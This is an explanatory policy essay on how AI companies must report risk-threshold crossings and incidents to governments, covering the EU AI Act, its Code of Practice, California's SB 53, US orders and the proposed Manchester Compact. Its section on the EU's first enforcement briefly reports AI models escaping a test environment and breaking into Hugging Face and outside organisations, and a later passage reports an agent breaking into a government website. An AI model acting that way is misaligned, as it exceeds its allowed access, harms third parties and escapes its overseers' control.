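The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Pistillo explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The EU presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed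 that these rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. In their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Under the Act, these companies must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed way to do this. Companies can also comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so only those that sign the code must make the specific reports described below. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from any of these companies, and it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

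The Code calls its thresholds "systemic risk tiers". Companies must define their tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise they must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, which goes further than the Seoul commitments. But companies still choose the tiers and decide whether a model has reached one.

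Suppose Company A, whose trial found an uplift of 30 points, has signed the Code. It must give the Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of approving it. In the framework, A must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached. This estimate is close to the forecast Belfield proposed and is the earliest warning available under any of these instruments. Officials in Brussels might learn in January that A expects to reach its biological tier by summer. However, the estimate can be a wide range of dates, and A needs to review the framework only once a year if nothing important changes.

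A has until it puts the model on the EU market to report the trial's 30-point result to the Office, in a "Model Report". The report must include all relevant test results, how A scored them, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and A's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. Company B, which recorded no crossing because it counted its safeguards, would have to make the same comparison, so the Office would see 30 points from both companies. This solves much of the problem of differing thresholds.

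The timing is a bigger problem, because European hospitals and laboratory suppliers would have no time to prepare if the Office heard of the result on launch day. A may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent a shorter interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. If A never puts the model on the market because its safeguards failed, it owes no Model Report. The Office might then learn only indirectly that the model had crossed the threshold, when A next revises its framework.

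Companies have firmer deadlines once something has gone wrong. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If somebody stole the weights of A's model before release, A would have five days to report the theft, even though it had not been required to report promptly the ability that made the theft dangerous. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

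A's home government also has some control over what the AI Office sees. Companies may black out parts of a Model Report if national security laws that apply to them require it. The US government blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, so it might well want A to withhold the details of a weapons test. The Code also doesn't require A to send the report to EU member states, so their governments may depend on the AI Office to tell them about it.

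### Models that a company uses only internally

A company's staff may use a model long before anyone else can. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It is unclear whether EU law covers a model during such a period, or a model that the company never releases.

There are good arguments that the EU AI Act covers AI that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and its definition of an AI system does not depend on whether outsiders use it. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts some models used for purely internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that the internal-use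 exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

However, the same recital excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before it puts them on the market. Pistillo reconciles the provisions by concluding that internal use triggers the Act unless the company developed and uses the model only for scientific research and development. This exception could be large, because one important use of a company's best model is to help build the next one.

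If A's model runs in California and only its Californian staff use it, A can also argue that it has not put anything into service "in the Union". Pistillo considers an argument that the law applies if people in the EU use the system's output, which might cover some of these cases. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, European officials can't count on hearing about a model that stays inside an American company.

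### Whether the Office may warn countries outside the EU

The EU AI Act allows the EU to share what it learns with foreign governments but doesn't require it to. Under *Article 78*, the Commission and member states "may exchange" confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, provided they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article also doesn't affect existing rights and duties concerning "the dissemination of warnings", including in cross-border cooperation. The EU's AI Office can therefore probably send a short notice to the British or Kenyan government, but no country outside the EU can require it to do so.

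The arrangement for confidential details covers "regulatory authorities", a term that may exclude a health ministry or even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulations to enforce. Kenya would need both a suitable regulator and an agreement with the EU before it could receive anything confidential. Until then it would have to rely on the summaries that companies publish, from which they may remove sensitive passages.

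The experts who led the drafting wanted the Office to do more than this. In their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they urged it to use its "unique insights" to work closely with other jurisdictions, while respecting trade secrets and security. They also wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. An understaffed office will presumably attend to its own market before it informs foreign governments.

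### The first test of the EU's powers

The Commission first used its new powers in response to incidents rather than threshold crossings. In summer 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

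Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. It sent the requests in October, about three months after OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident in July. European officials were still asking a question as basic as where the victims were. Part of the delay arose because the Commission could not enforce the rules until August.

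As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. If they are right, the EU's powers are weakest during testing, when companies discover most threshold crossings.

### American rules that stop at home

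California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, according to METR. Unlike the EU's law, it expressly covers the risks of models that a company uses internally. Developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks, along with reports of critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California officials therefore have a clearer claim to information about an unreleased model than EU officials do, but they have no duty to share it with another country.

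President Trump's executive order of June 2026 concerns government access to models rather than risk thresholds. It called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days would give the government enough time to warn US allies. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials plan to warn them.

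### Countries that could follow the European route

South Korea and Australia may also obtain information by regulating access to their markets. The ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) describes both efforts. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems, set up a way to monitor incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. These duties apply only to systems that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. American companies with Korean customers would presumably have to comply for any such system.

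Australia's government says OpenAI notified it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. This is a rare public case of an American AI company directly telling a foreign government about dangerous behaviour by its system. But Australia was the victim, and its government considered the disclosure inadequate. In response, it plans to create a regulator and to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier companies that want to do business in the country. It has not settled the details or dates.

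This route works best for governments whose markets are too valuable for a company to leave. Kenya could pass the same law as the EU, but a company might leave the Kenyan market rather than comply. Kenya would then get no reports but would still face the danger.

### The voluntary texts of 2026

Governments without such a market would have to rely on voluntary promises, and the pledges of 2026 offer them very little. At the New Delhi summit in February, companies committed to sharing anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improving testing across languages and local contexts, but neither commitment involves telling a government about a dangerous model. A labour ministry might find the first useful, and the second could make models safer for people who don't speak English.

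In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the commitment's four points call for the companies to monitor what their models can do, give oversight staff enough power, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent committee of the board review internal progress reports. In this account, the board might learn that a model has crossed a risk threshold, but no provision commits the companies to telling a foreign government or even the American one.

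The commitment could still make crossings harder to hide, because a good outside assessor might notice if Company A repeated its trial until it got a convenient result. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The administration has since set deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, but these are for setting up safety teams, assessments, controls and committees. Londono (2026) welcomes the move towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

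The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The subjects of the ten principles include human control, fairness, dignity and the environment, and the companies agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". "Transparent" here describes the models, though a generous reader might extend it to openness with governments. LaCasse identifies no one who would receive warnings and finds it unclear whether the principles are binding.

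### Agreements between companies and safety institutes

A government can also make its own arrangement with a company. On 17 June 2026, five days after the US export-control order, South Korea's science ministry announced a memorandum between OpenAI and the country's AI safety institute. The two will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and will exchange technical information on testing models in Korean, according to IANS's *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (2026). OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan.

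The reported terms do not oblige OpenAI to tell South Korea if a model crosses a threshold. The memorandum gives Korean officials contacts at OpenAI, and over time they may learn enough to ask good questions. Britain's experience suggests that such a relationship can be worth more than a formal promise, since its institute got early access to OpenAI's models without one. But Korean officials would depend on OpenAI's goodwill and on Washington not interfering.

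Each such agreement also links only one company to one country. The twenty Seoul signatories would need 3,840 agreements for each company to have one with every United Nations member other than its home country.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a single agreement instead. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global deal on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out four aims, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, AI should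 serve the public, and it should stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the remaining aim could fill the gap left at Seoul. Developers would inform governments and the public about the risks, and would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". Burnham used the plural "governments" and did not limit it to home governments. This was the closest Britain had come to proposing a duty to warn other countries since its guide of October 2023.

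Almost everything else is undecided, including whether the compact would bind anyone. Crossing a threshold is a risk but not yet an incident, and only incidents have to be reported quickly. Negotiators could therefore meet the aim with an annual report on risks. They also have to decide whether companies would contact foreign governments directly or go through their own. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain could take a deadline from its own cybersecurity bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

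The G20 is a promising forum for agreeing on such a duty. Its members include the home governments of eighteen of the twenty signatories; the other two signatories are based in the United Arab Emirates. A G20 agreement would include both China and the United States, which neither the Seoul texts nor the Paris statement did. Kenya is not a member, although the African Union has a seat. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need the agreement of the United States, China and Russia.

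There is no text yet, so the best guide to the objections is what governments and companies have said elsewhere. Duball reports that the US administration prefers self-regulation and that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI. After the June export-control order, American officials are also unlikely to welcome a rule that requires warning Beijing and Moscow about American models.

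Burnham wants an international agreement before he introduces a British AI law, but members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept duties that Britain has not yet imposed on companies in its own market.

The companies' position is less clear. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his announcement, but his office did not report whether either supported the compact. Companies could object to writing more reports in addition to those for the EU and California. That would be a weak objection to a short notice, because a company that has written a Model Report for the EU could send its main finding to other governments with almost no extra work. Companies would have a stronger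 case for objecting to some of the governments on the list.
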